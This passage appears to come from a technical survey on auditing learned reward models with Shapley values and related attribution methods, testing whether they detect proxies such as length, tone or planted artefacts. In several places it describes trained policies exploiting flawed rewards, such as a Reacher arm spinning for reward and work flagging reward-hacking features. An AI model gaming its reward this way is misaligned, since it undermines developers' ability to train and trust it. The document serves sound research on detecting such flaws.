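Grouping tokens into larger players can reverse the ranking, even when the reward model and the reply stay the same. If the answer is in a 15-token sentence and absent text is deleted, that sentence gets 2.15. If the other 285 tokens form a single player, that player gets 2.85 and seems to matter more than the answer. If an auditor instead divides those tokens into 19 sentences of equal length, each gets 0.15 and the answer again seems to matter most.

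An auditor can guard against part of this problem by adding up the credit of all tokens that carry no content and by scoring fully masked replies of several lengths. If the score of a masked reply rises with the number of masks, some of the length reward is in the baseline. A real reward model may respond only partly to the number of masks, which would split the length reward between the baseline and the tokens.

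### Order and fluency

A Shapley value gives the same total weight to every coalition size. For a reply of 300 tokens, about a tenth of the weight goes to texts that keep at least 90% of the other tokens, and half goes to texts missing more than half of them. Reward models learn from complete replies, so most of the weight goes to scores for inputs unlike the training data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reward model can score partial texts meaningfully, an assumption that may fail for a model that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem.

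Removing a token can also leave a fluent text with a different meaning. For example, "This drug is not safe for children" means the opposite without "not". If the reward model scores the correct warning higher, "not" may get most of the credit, although the word has no value elsewhere. Using phrases or sentences as units causes this problem less often, but removing a sentence can still change what "it" refers to in the next one. Owen values help a little, because they add or remove most of the text in whole blocks.

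Cao and colleagues suggest ideally keeping the units in S fixed and letting the current policy write the rest. This would produce fluent texts, but it amounts to an observational value function for the policy's own writing. If the policy usually follows a formal opening with a long reply, the opening would get credit for the reply's length, even if formality doesn't affect the reward model's score.

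In *ShapE-GRPO*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection that using Shapley values within a single response is less justified because its tokens or sentences are not interchangeable in position. Swapping two of them usually changes the meaning. They use whole candidate answers as players instead. A user shown several suggestions will take the best, so the value of a set is its highest rating, whatever the order. Three suggestions rated 5, 4 and 3 are worth 5 together and get credits of 2.5, 1.5 and 1.

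The objection seems too strong as a point about the axioms. Shapley's theorem needs one value for every subset of players, and keeping the units in their original order supplies this. But the objection does identify something token attributions leave out, which is the effect of position. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores for flattery at the start of a reply but not at the end. If a reply opens with a flattering sentence, every coalition that contains the sentence has it at the start, so the sentence gets credit but the effect of its position isn't measured. An auditor would have to move the sentence to find out that position matters.

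### Attributing the gap between two responses

Preference data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so it is natural to explain a difference instead of a single score. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, Chau and colleagues, 2022) introduces Pref-SHAP, which does this for pairs of items described by the same features, such as the height and age of two tennis players. When a feature joins the coalition, its value becomes known for both items at once, and each feature gets one credit for its effect on the comparison.

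If a model gives each item a single score and compares the scores, Pref-SHAP reduces to subtracting one item's Shapley values from the other's. Hu and colleagues warn that this subtraction explains preferences correctly only if they are rankable, with no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They simulated 40,000 contests among items in three clusters, where the deciding feature depended on which clusters the two items came from. A model with one score per item predicted the outcomes with an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing, while a model that compared pairs directly reached 0.98. For contests between the first two clusters, Pref-SHAP on the pairwise model identified the deciding feature, but subtracting the score-based model's Shapley values did not.

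Preference cycles matter less when auditing a standard reward model, because it gives every response a single score and its preferences can therefore always be ranked, even when people's can't. Subtracting one response's credits from the other's then matches how the model compares them. This also has an advantage over explaining one score. When both responses have the same features and reference distribution, the average score and any constant for the prompt cancel, so the remaining credits sum to the difference between the two scores.

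The choice of value function still matters, and Pref-SHAP uses the observational one. If the reward depends only on quality, and quality and length have a correlation of 0.8, two answers of equal quality get the same score even when one is two standard deviations longer. Yet the observational credits for the difference in score are +0.8 for the longer answer's length and −0.8 for its quality, as if it were lower in quality and its length made up for that. The interventional credits are both zero.

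Subtracting one reply's credits from another's is less useful when the players are tokens, because two replies usually share few tokens and their baselines may differ. The earlier 300-token reply scores 5.0 and a 100-token reply with the same correct answer scores 3.0, so the gap of 2.0 is entirely due to length. If masked tokens still count toward length, the token credits sum to 2.0 in each reply, and the difference between the sums is zero. The whole gap is between the baselines, 3.0 and 1.0, which a heat map of the tokens does not show.

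### Attributes as players

An auditor can avoid partial texts by describing each reply with a list of attributes and measuring how the score varies with them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) did this with Anthropic's 160,800 pairs of replies about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the replies with 19 features, which did not include length. Two, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets the training was meant to reward, and the other 17 were possible "spoilers", such as eloquence and positive sentiment.

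Revel and colleagues then fitted a linear regression of the reward on the labels:

$$r(t)=\alpha_i+\sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\,t(\tau)+\varepsilon.$$

Here t(τ) indicates whether reply t has feature τ, and α_i is a separate constant for each prompt, which absorbs the arbitrary offset in that prompt's scores. They ran the regression for two versions of an open reward model from OpenAssistant, one before training on these preferences and one after.

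| Feature | Coefficient before | Coefficient after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |

The comparison between the two versions is the most informative part because both scored the same replies with the same labels, so the rise in the coefficient for harmlessness must come from a change in the model. In 26% of pairs, the trained model still scored the reply people had rejected higher. The human choices may be partly at fault, since GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with them on only 34% of the pairs that both versions got wrong, compared with 86% of those that both got right.

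A single coefficient is harder to interpret. Revel and colleagues describe the 2.09 as the difference that harmlessness makes with all other features held constant, but the regression holds only the other labels constant, and only statistically. They didn't make harmful replies harmless and score them again, though they did rewrite the style of a small sample of replies, which is closer to a counterfactual test. The coefficient for coherence suggests why this matters, since it's unlikely that the trained model penalizes coherence as such. The label probably stands in for something else that the other labels don't capture.

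The two-feature reward r = a·q + b·l shows how this can happen. If an auditor measures both quality and length without error, the regression recovers a and b exactly, so the coefficients measure reliance. But if she leaves length out, the coefficient on quality becomes a + ρb, where ρ is the correlation between quality and length. If ρ is 0.8 and the reward depends only on length, quality would still get a coefficient of 0.8b. Eloquent replies may well be longer, so some of the coefficient on eloquence in SEAL could reflect length.

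Errors in the labels also move credit between features. Suppose a fifth of the variance in the auditor's measure of quality is random noise, while she measures length exactly. For a reward that depends only on quality, the regression gives quality a coefficient of 0.59 and length one of 0.33. Such an audit will tend to find length bias even where there is none, because quality is harder to measure accurately than length. Revel and colleagues had two other language models label 1% of the data. Their labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's for harmlessness and coherence, but for sentiment and eloquence the labels were in some cases entirely uncorrelated.

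Revel and colleagues checked for collinearity and excluded any feature when the others explained more than 80% of its variance, which is the usual threshold. If only two features are correlated, both pass at any correlation up to 0.89. The check protects against unstable coefficients, but it cannot detect an attribute that nobody labelled.

### Shapley shares of explained variance

Statisticians also use Shapley values to divide a regression's explained variance among its predictors. The players are the attributes, and v(S) is R², the share of the variance in scores that a regression on the attributes in S explains. Each attribute gets a percentage, so an audit can report appealing results such as "length accounts for 32% of the variation in reward".

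In the two-feature case with ρ = 0.8, if the reward depends only on quality, then quality alone explains all of its variance and length alone explains ρ² = 64%. Length contributes 64 percentage points if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley share is the average of the two, 32%. The table compares three rewards.

| Reward | Regression coefficients (quality, length) | Share for quality | Share for length |
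|---|---|---|---|
| q | 1, 0 | 68% | 32% |
| l | 0, 1 | 32% | 68% |
| 5q − 4l | 5, −4 | 68% | 32% |

A reward that ignores length and one that penalises it heavily get identical shares. For 5q − 4l, length alone explains none of the variance, because the penalty cancels the benefit of the quality that comes with length, but length explains 64% once quality is known. These two contributions are reversed for the reward that ignores length, so averaging over orders gives the same result. The regression coefficients distinguish all three rewards, so in this case the Shapley calculation loses information that the auditor already had.

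The shares have the same correlation problem because R² measures how well the attributes in S predict the score, including any part of it that comes from attributes outside S. In this example, R² is the variance of the observational v(S) across answers, divided by the variance of the reward. As the correlation between quality and length approaches 1, both shares approach 50% for all three rewards.

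The shares also depend on how much each attribute varies in the dataset. If r = q + l, and quality and length are uncorrelated and have the same spread, each gets 50%. In a second dataset where the spread of lengths is half as large, length gets only 20% under the same model. A low share for length may therefore mean only that the audited replies were all about equally long, in which case the developer can infer little from it about a policy that can write much longer ones.

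To set up an attribute game about the model itself, someone has to rewrite replies to cover each combination of attributes and have the model score them. The opening example has four such scores, for answers that are short or long and correct or incorrect. Shapley values can summarise the scores, but the evidence about reliance comes from the rewritten replies.

### Features inside the reward model

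Some recent work uses features of the reward model's internal state as the units of credit. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each one corresponds to a recognisable concept. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build a reward model around this idea. It takes the internal state at the last token of the reply, halfway through a Llama 3 language model, converts it into feature strengths z, and computes

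$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i z_i.$$

Since the reward is a weighted sum, feature i contributes exactly w_i z_i. This is also its Shapley value against a baseline where every feature is zero, so there is no need to sample coalitions. At most 3 features are active for every 64 dimensions of the internal state (192 active features in the larger Llama model), which keeps the list readable. The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model built on Llama 8B.

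Each feature's contribution is exact, but GPT-4o guessed its meaning from passages that activate it. GPT-4o named one feature with a positive weight "ethical considerations", yet one of the passages shown for it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature may respond partly to polite closing lines. That would be the kind of proxy an auditor wants to find, but an auditor who relied on the name would miss it.

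Zhang and colleagues also tested their control over the model by multiplying the weight of a safety-related feature. Scores rose for the preferred replies to safety questions and hardly changed for other replies. This shows that the feature is active mostly on those preferred replies, since changing a weight only affects replies where its feature is active. But it doesn't show what in the text activates the feature. Testing whether that is safe content or the usual wording of a refusal would require changing one and keeping the other.

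Their method requires training a new reward model, so it cannot audit an existing one. *SAFER* (2025) instead applies a sparse autoencoder to a trained reward model and looks for safety-related features by comparing the model's internal states on chosen and rejected replies. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) ranks features by how much their average activation differs between two classes of text. The differences are small, about 0.1, and spread over many features. One of the highest-ranked features responds to mathematical symbols, and another to words such as "think" and "remember" but also to common function words. The paper does not claim that these features cause the reasoning they accompany. A difference in average activation is only an association in the dataset, so a feature that tracks length could rank highly wherever one class of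 text tends to be longer.

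## Attribution tested on learned reward functions with known flaws

To test whether attribution detects proxies in practice, researchers need learned rewards whose flaws they can confirm some other way. Michaud and colleagues ran the first such study in 2020. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) still considered it the only attempt to interpret deep learned rewards, although Tien and colleagues had published gradient maps of such rewards in 2022.

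Michaud and colleagues trained networks directly on an environment's true reward instead of on preferences, using transitions recorded while an expert policy played. This should be easier than learning from noisy human comparisons, but the networks still learned some odd rules.

### Maps to suggest a flaw, handmade inputs to confirm it

In their gridworld, a goal block is in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and an agent earns 1 when it covers the block and 0 otherwise. The learned reward takes one image from before each move and one from after. The environment's code finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent covers it in the second.

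The gradient of the learned reward was far larger for pixels in the second image than in the first, so the network was probably not doing the same check. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a simpler rule, which outputs 0 if a goal block is visible in the second image and 1 if none is. This rule works on the training data because the goal disappears only when the agent stands on it. They then made images by hand to test the guess.

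| Second image | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Agent on one goal, another goal visible | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Agent on one goal, many others visible | 1 | Negative |

The gradient map showed which image mattered, but it took the handmade images to show what the network computed from it.

Michaud and colleagues blurred one region of the screen at a time in two Atari games and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. Blurring the ball usually had the largest effect in Breakout, while blurring the score display did in Seaquest. The games differ because Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same step as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help the network predict the reward. When they removed the score display, the predicted reward did not change in Breakout but became much noisier in Seaquest.

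They also trained policies on the true and learned rewards, with and without the display.

| Game | Score display | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Present | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout | Absent | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest | Present | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Absent | 934 | 540 |

Without the display, the policy trained on the learned Seaquest reward earned 58% as much as the one trained on the true reward, compared with 35% in Breakout. The learned reward did worse in Breakout, yet an auditor using the maps would worry about Seaquest and not Breakout. The paper gives no measure of spread for these returns, so the comparison is rough. The Seaquest proxy may have done little harm because the display changes only when the player scores, so a policy can't exploit it without scoring.

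### How little "performed poorly" establishes

Michaud and colleagues also tried Shapley values, integrated gradients, DeepLift (which passes differences from a reference input back through the network) and Guided Grad-CAM (a heat-map method for image networks). They report only that these methods performed poorly in their setting. They don't say what baseline or players they used, how many samples they took, or how they judged a map to be poor.

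Too few samples could be the reason. Each Atari observation has four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 pixel values. If each pixel value is a player, a single random order takes about 28,000 evaluations of the network and gives only one noisy estimate of each player's contribution.

The baseline could also be the reason, as a calculation for the gridworld shows. Suppose the goal is in the top left corner and the agent has just stepped onto it, so the correct reward and the simpler rule both give 1. Let each square of each image be a player, and assume that both rules hold exactly, even for hybrid images. The table gives the Shapley values for three baselines. In the last two, the agent is in the middle of the grid.

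| Baseline | Correct reward | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| Blank images | ½ to the top left square in each image | 0 everywhere |
| Goal in the top left | 1 to the top left square, second image | 1 to the top left square, second image |
| Goal in the bottom right | ½ to the top left square in each image | 1 to the bottom right square, second image |

With blank images as the baseline, the simpler rule gives an empty map for the move that earns the reward, because no goal is visible in either the real second image or the blank one. A researcher could reasonably call that poor performance even though the calculation is exact. If the baseline instead shows the goal in the bottom right, the rule gives all the credit to that corner, which is empty in the real image, and this would alert an auditor that something is wrong. Interventional Shapley values could therefore have revealed this flaw,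 given a suitable baseline. The remark that they performed poorly is weak evidence against them, since the problem may have been how someone applied them.

### Rewards learned from preferences

Tien and colleagues trained reward models on synthetic preferences. They added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy to produce 324 trajectories, then used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs. In one task, Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a patient or scratches an itch on the patient's arm.

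| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

In every task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the more successful policy trained on the true reward (45.0 versus 3.4 in Reacher), so poor policy training does not explain these failures.

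To diagnose the failures, Tien and colleagues computed the gradient of the learned reward at each step of a trajectory from the trained policy and mapped how much each input varied. The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. The true reward does not depend on angular velocity, but the learned reward had a slightly positive gradient for it. Although this gradient was small, the spinning made the velocity so large that the policy earned a high learned reward.

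A ranking by average attribution on the training data could easily miss such a feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, the learned reward adds 0.01 per unit of velocity and velocities in the data typically differ from their mean by 5. The average interventional credit is then 0.05, but a policy that spins 500 units faster than the mean gets 5 points from the same weight.

When Tien and colleagues removed all irrelevant inputs, the Reacher policy improved greatly, which supports the diagnosis. They also trained the feeding reward without the inputs that describe the food. The gradient maps then showed more weight on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action, none of which affects the true reward. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time.

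These experiments used gradients, not Shapley values, to explain failures that had already happened. The researchers made the maps from the trained policies' own trajectories and knew which inputs the true reward used. An auditor who inspects a reward model before training a policy has neither advantage. The study also does not report how often the maps would identify a bad reward or wrongly flag a good one.

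### A flaw in how the reward uses the right feature

Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the main error involved a relevant input. Let d be the signed distance from the spoon to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The intended reward, simplified, is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward is −d, which keeps rising as the spoon goes past the mouth.

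Suppose d is uniform between 0 and 1 in the training data. The two rewards are equal throughout that range and average −0.5. With one feature, the attribution is the score minus this average.

| Position of the spoon | Intended reward | Learned reward | Attribution to d, intended | Attribution to d, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| d = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
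| d = −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

At any position in the data, both rewards have the same Shapley values and the same integrated gradients from a baseline within the range. Their plain gradients also match at positions in the data short of the mouth. The credit goes to distance to the mouth, which is the feature that should matter, so an auditor who checks whether the reward "uses distance" would approve the learned reward.

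Interventional attributions helped in the earlier examples with quality and length because they score combinations of features that never occur in the data. They don't help here, because each combination takes its value of d from a real example, so d is always between 0 and 1, however many other features there are. Shuffling each column of the data separately fails for the same reason.

The real training data included some positions behind the head, but adding a few to the baseline barely changes the attributions. If 2% of the baseline examples have d = −0.3 and the rest are uniform as before, the credit at d = 0.2 becomes 0.296 for the intended reward and 0.284 for the learned one.

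Only scores at negative d clearly separate the two rewards, and even there an auditor has to know what to look for, because both attributions are positive at d = −0.3. The flaw shows in the learned reward's attribution to d, which is higher behind the head (0.8) than at the mouth (0.5). The gradient is a clearer signal because it should change sign at the mouth. Tien and colleagues found that it stayed nearly constant, which they could see because the policy had moved the spoon behind the head.

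They also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one using EPIC, a distance that ignores changes to a reward that don't affect how it ranks policies. In the feeding task, a reward trained on preferences with random errors was closer to the true reward on the training data than one trained on error-free preferences (0.136 against 0.165). But it was farther from the true reward on the states that trained policies visited (0.164 against 0.130), so distance on the training data didn't predict which reward would be closer on those states.

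### When a flagged feature does no harm

An attribution can also be correct about reliance and still raise a needless alarm. In potential-based shaping, someone picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds the discounted change in it to the reward for every move:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here s and s′ are the states before and after action a, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Over a whole trajectory, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all but the first cancel:

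$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

For episodes that end, the final state must have a potential of zero. The policy does not choose the starting state s₀, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that the ranking of policies stays the same whatever the rules of the environment.

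Suppose a reward of 1 for braking is shaped with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 when the dashboard lamp is on and 0 when it is off. Turning on the lamp earns 9 extra points. Turning it off at the next step loses 10 points, or 9 after discounting, which cancels the gain. Leaving it on loses 1 point at every later step, and these losses also add up to 9 after discounting. No policy gains anything from the lamp, even if the car has a separate switch for it.

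Interventional attributions would still rank the lamp first, because the reward has a weight of 9 on the lamp after the move and −10 on the lamp before it, compared with 1 on the brakes. That ranking is correct in the sense that changing the lamp alone changes the reward, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to predict exploitation. Treating the two lamp inputs as one player would reduce the problem, since a lamp that is on both before and after a move contributes only −1.

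Jenner and Gleave propose removing such shaping before inspecting the reward. They train a network to choose the potential that makes the reward simplest, for example by minimizing the reward's average absolute value. In a 10-by-10 gridworld with a reward of 1 at a single goal square, this largely recovered the original reward from several shaped versions, including one with random shaping. A reward learned from synthetic preferences still looked noisy afterwards, which they take as a sign that it contained real errors. They plotted the simplified rewards to inspect them but did not run attribution methods.

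When a language reward model scores each complete response once, shaping cannot explain a difference in score between two responses to the same prompt. The whole response counts as a single move to a final state, whose potential must be zero, so shaping can only add the same amount to every response to a given prompt.

### Explaining the agent instead

To avoid these problems, an auditor might instead attribute the trained agent's behaviour to its observations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that the attributions depend on which part of the agent the auditor explains.

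One option is the value function, here meaning the agent's prediction of its future reward (not the rule that scores coalitions). In one of their gridworlds, the best action is always to go north. The predicted return is 9 from the two squares nearest the goal and 8 from the two squares behind them, for an average of 8.5. For an agent in the back row, learning its row lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether or not it already knows its column, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent would go north anyway, so knowing its row doesn't affect its performance.

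The reverse happens in noughts and crosses. An optimal player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted return is zero in every position and every square gets zero credit, including the two that show that the player must block.

Attributing the policy's actions has a different limitation, which is that it can credit features that don't affect performance. For example, if a road sign makes a driver turn left when the route to the right is just as short, the sign gets credit for the turn. Beechey and colleagues therefore propose hiding features from the agent and measuring how its actual return changes. In the gridworld where north is always best, this method correctly gives both coordinates an attribution of zero.

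None of these methods reliably shows what the learned reward function rewards. For example, an agent rewarded for lighting the lamp might press the switch at every step, whatever it observes. Its actions do not depend on any feature, so every feature gets zero credit for both the agent's behaviour and its performance, even though the proxy caused all of that behaviour. Performance attributions also need a reward function to measure performance. Under the learned reward, exploiting a proxy counts as doing well. Using the intended reward would require the function that the developers were unable to write down.

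Later work has refined these methods but has not applied them to learned rewards. Beechey and colleagues' extended framework explains behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train a network to estimate the attributions for all states at once, since exact calculation is impractical for most real problems. *ReShap* (2026) attributes a policy's actions to state features using an observational value function.

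### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a test, in 2025 or 2026, of a Shapley-style method on a reward model with a planted bias, so there is no measured rate at which such methods find proxies in reward models or raise false alarms. Koo and colleagues and Cao and colleagues computed Shapley values on language reward models, but used them to train policies. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on interpreting reward models and lists counterfactual rewriting, sparse autoencoders and models with separate scores for several qualities, but no Shapley audits.

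The closest recent test, *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), examines the internal parts of two open language reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each model has 64 blocks that add to an internal state, from which a final linear layer computes the score. The score is therefore an exact sum of the blocks' direct contributions, plus terms for the input and a constant. Nadaf compared the size of each block's contribution with the effect of replacing the block's activity with that from the other response in a preference pair.

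The two measures did not agree, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. For a Skywork pair about helpfulness, the last feed-forward block had the largest direct contribution, at 5.60 points, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the activity of the first feed-forward block had the largest effect, at 30.31 points. This makes sense because every later block builds on the early ones, and a direct contribution leaves out those indirect effects.

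Nadaf tested only three preference pairs per model, and the contributions were not Shapley values of input features. But the result shows that contributions can add up exactly to the score and still fail to predict the effect of changing one of the parts.

*IR³* (2026) comes closer to looking for known flaws. It expresses a reconstructed reward as a weighted sum of sparse-autoencoder features, then flags the features whose contributions are unusually high on known examples of reward hacking. An auditor must already have such examples, and a flagged feature may accompany the hacking without causing it.

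Suitable test environments already exist. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six gridworld tasks with planted spurious features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and calms when it stops. If the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is a good predictor of success, even though stopping anywhere would calm the water. They used the tasks to compare ways of training reward models. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, also focus on prevention, by collecting a stated reason with each preference.

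The water tasks would suit a test of attribution because training does not always produce the flaw. Across five random seeds, some of the learned rewards favoured the real goal and others favoured the spurious one. An auditor could compute Shapley values for each reward without knowing which were flawed, judge which relied on the water, and compare those judgements with how the trained policies behaved. Researchers have run controlled tests with planted features on classifiers, but apparently not on reward models.

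## Detection rates and false alarms with planted spurious features

To get a classifier with a known flaw, researchers usually plant the flaw. They add a mark, a word or a blur to the training examples of one class, train a network on the result, and check that it has learned to use the addition. (Bilodeau and colleagues' ROC experiments, in which Shapley values did little better than guessing, used networks with nothing planted in them.)

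Attribution methods work on any function that returns a number, so they apply to both classifiers and reward models. A binary classifier's output before the final sigmoid is the log-odds of a label, just as the difference between two rewards is the log-odds of a choice. The problems that baselines, correlated inputs and sampling noise cause for classifiers therefore also arise in reward models.

The planted flaws resemble proxies in reward models less closely. A hospital tag occupies one corner of an X-ray, while an answer's length or tone depends on all of its words. Experimenters usually make the planted feature a near-perfect predictor of the label, so the network relies on it heavily, whereas a reward model may give a proxy modest weight alongside real quality. Training also pushes a policy toward whatever raises the reward, while no similar process shapes the X-rays a hospital's classifier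 receives. A method that misses a conspicuous tag in a classifier will probably miss subtler proxies in a reward model, but finding the tag doesn't guarantee that the method will detect reliance on length.

### Training sets that force reliance on an artefact

The hard part of such a test is knowing the correct attribution. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, varied how often certain features appeared in the training images, so that a feature should matter more to one network than to another. Some of the seven methods they tested tended to give higher attributions to less important features, which was early evidence of false alarms. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, objected to part of this design. If the foreground and the background both predict the label, a network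 may use the background alone, and a low attribution to the foreground would then be correct.

Zhou and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by making the artefact the only feature that predicted the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, replaced the labels with random ones, and altered only the images whose new label was positive, using a blur, a change of brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. A network could therefore do better than chance only by using the alteration. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy on test images. In these networks, nearly all the attribution should have fallen inside the region that the alteration could affect.

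SHAP did best of the five methods, but on average only 69% of its attribution fell inside that region. A random map would have put 40% there, because the region covered 40% of the image. Per pixel, SHAP's attributions were about 3.3 times as large inside the region as outside it. That may be enough to draw attention to a compact watermark, but almost a third of the attribution went to parts of the image that had no bearing on the label.

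Some of that third may not be error. A classifier's accuracy depends only on whether its output falls on the correct side of the threshold. If the output is about 8 for altered images and varies by 1 with the bird's plumage, accuracy is perfect, but the plumage should still receive some attribution. Such variation would matter more in a reward model, because the policy learns from the score itself.

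A network may not rely strongly on a planted feature. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) proposed hidden triggers, or trojans, as a benchmark for interpretability tools because they resemble the unexpected bugs auditors look for but have a known right answer. When the trigger was a strawberry patch, the network classified 92% of red wolves as geese. When the trigger was a fork that occurred naturally in the photograph, the network gave the intended wrong answer, a cicada, only 31% of the time. If an attribution map fails to show the fork, the method may have missed it, or the fork may have had little effect on how the network classified that image.

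### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone detect a spurious signal without knowing what to look for. The tasks were estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. In each task, they added a small text tag, vertical stripes or a background blur to the training images of a single class. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty carried the tag of one hospital.

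To check whether a network relied on the signal, the researchers took images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the marked class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched, and required a normal network to stay below 10% for every class and all three signals. This is a counterfactual test, so they judged the explanations against a ground truth established by changing the proxy directly.

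The paper compared heat maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. It treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Three measures, one with a variant, covered detection and false alarms. The table gives the results for the tag with integrated gradients, the only Shapley-family method in the paper.

| Measure | Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
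|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious network on tagged images; ideal map showing only the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| False alarm against ground truth | Normal network on tagged images; the same ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| False alarm | Normal and spurious networks, both on tagged images | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Cause for concern | Normal and spurious networks, both on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

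The known-signal scores suggest that the maps often pointed to the tag, but the maps of normal networks, which hardly used the tag, also resembled the ideal map. The scores of the two kinds of network differed by 0.21 for hands, 0.06 for knees and 0.02 for dogs. Judging by the published standard errors, the difference for dogs could easily be chance. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted on a photograph of a dog would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it.

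The formula for integrated gradients may explain some of these false alarms. It multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, usually an all-black image, so white letters get the largest multiplier. If the gradients were equally noisy everywhere, a white pixel would get five times the attribution of a grey pixel one-fifth as bright. This can't be the whole explanation, since plain gradients, which skip this multiplication, scored between 0.42 and 0.76 on the same measure. A normal network could also respond slightly to the tag without changing its classification, in which case some attribution to the tag would be correct.

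The background blur was much harder to find. Even though the researchers knew where the blur was, integrated gradients scored only 0.19 for hands, 0.17 for knees and 0.31 for dogs on the known-signal measure. (The appendix also gives 0.49 for hands, so the hands score is uncertain.) The false-alarm scores for blur were higher, at 0.47, 0.33 and 0.47. Blur changes a region's sharpness without adding an object that a map could outline, and in that respect it is more like an answer's tone than a tag is.

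The cause-for-concern measure simulates an auditor who has only untagged images. A high score means that the spurious network's maps look normal. Integrated gradients scores low, which by the paper's own definition should count in its favour, yet Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to reveal an unknown tag. That conclusion may still be right, because two networks can produce different maps for many reasons, and an auditor who sees one unfamiliar map cannot tell that a tag is the cause.

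### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also showed explanations for the dog networks to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they would be to recommend using each network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group that the network might rely on spurious signals. The heat maps came from SmoothGrad, a gradient method, so the study did not test a Shapley method. The table gives the median ratings.

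| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led people to reject the spurious network without a warning, and among people who were warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected it. These scores come from TCAV, which measures how sensitive the network is to a concept that the user names in advance, so it tests a specific suspicion. Heat maps were of some use, since people who saw them gave the spurious network a lower median rating than the normal one. But that rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and a person who gives a 3 hasn't identified the problem.

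### What the similarity scores leave out

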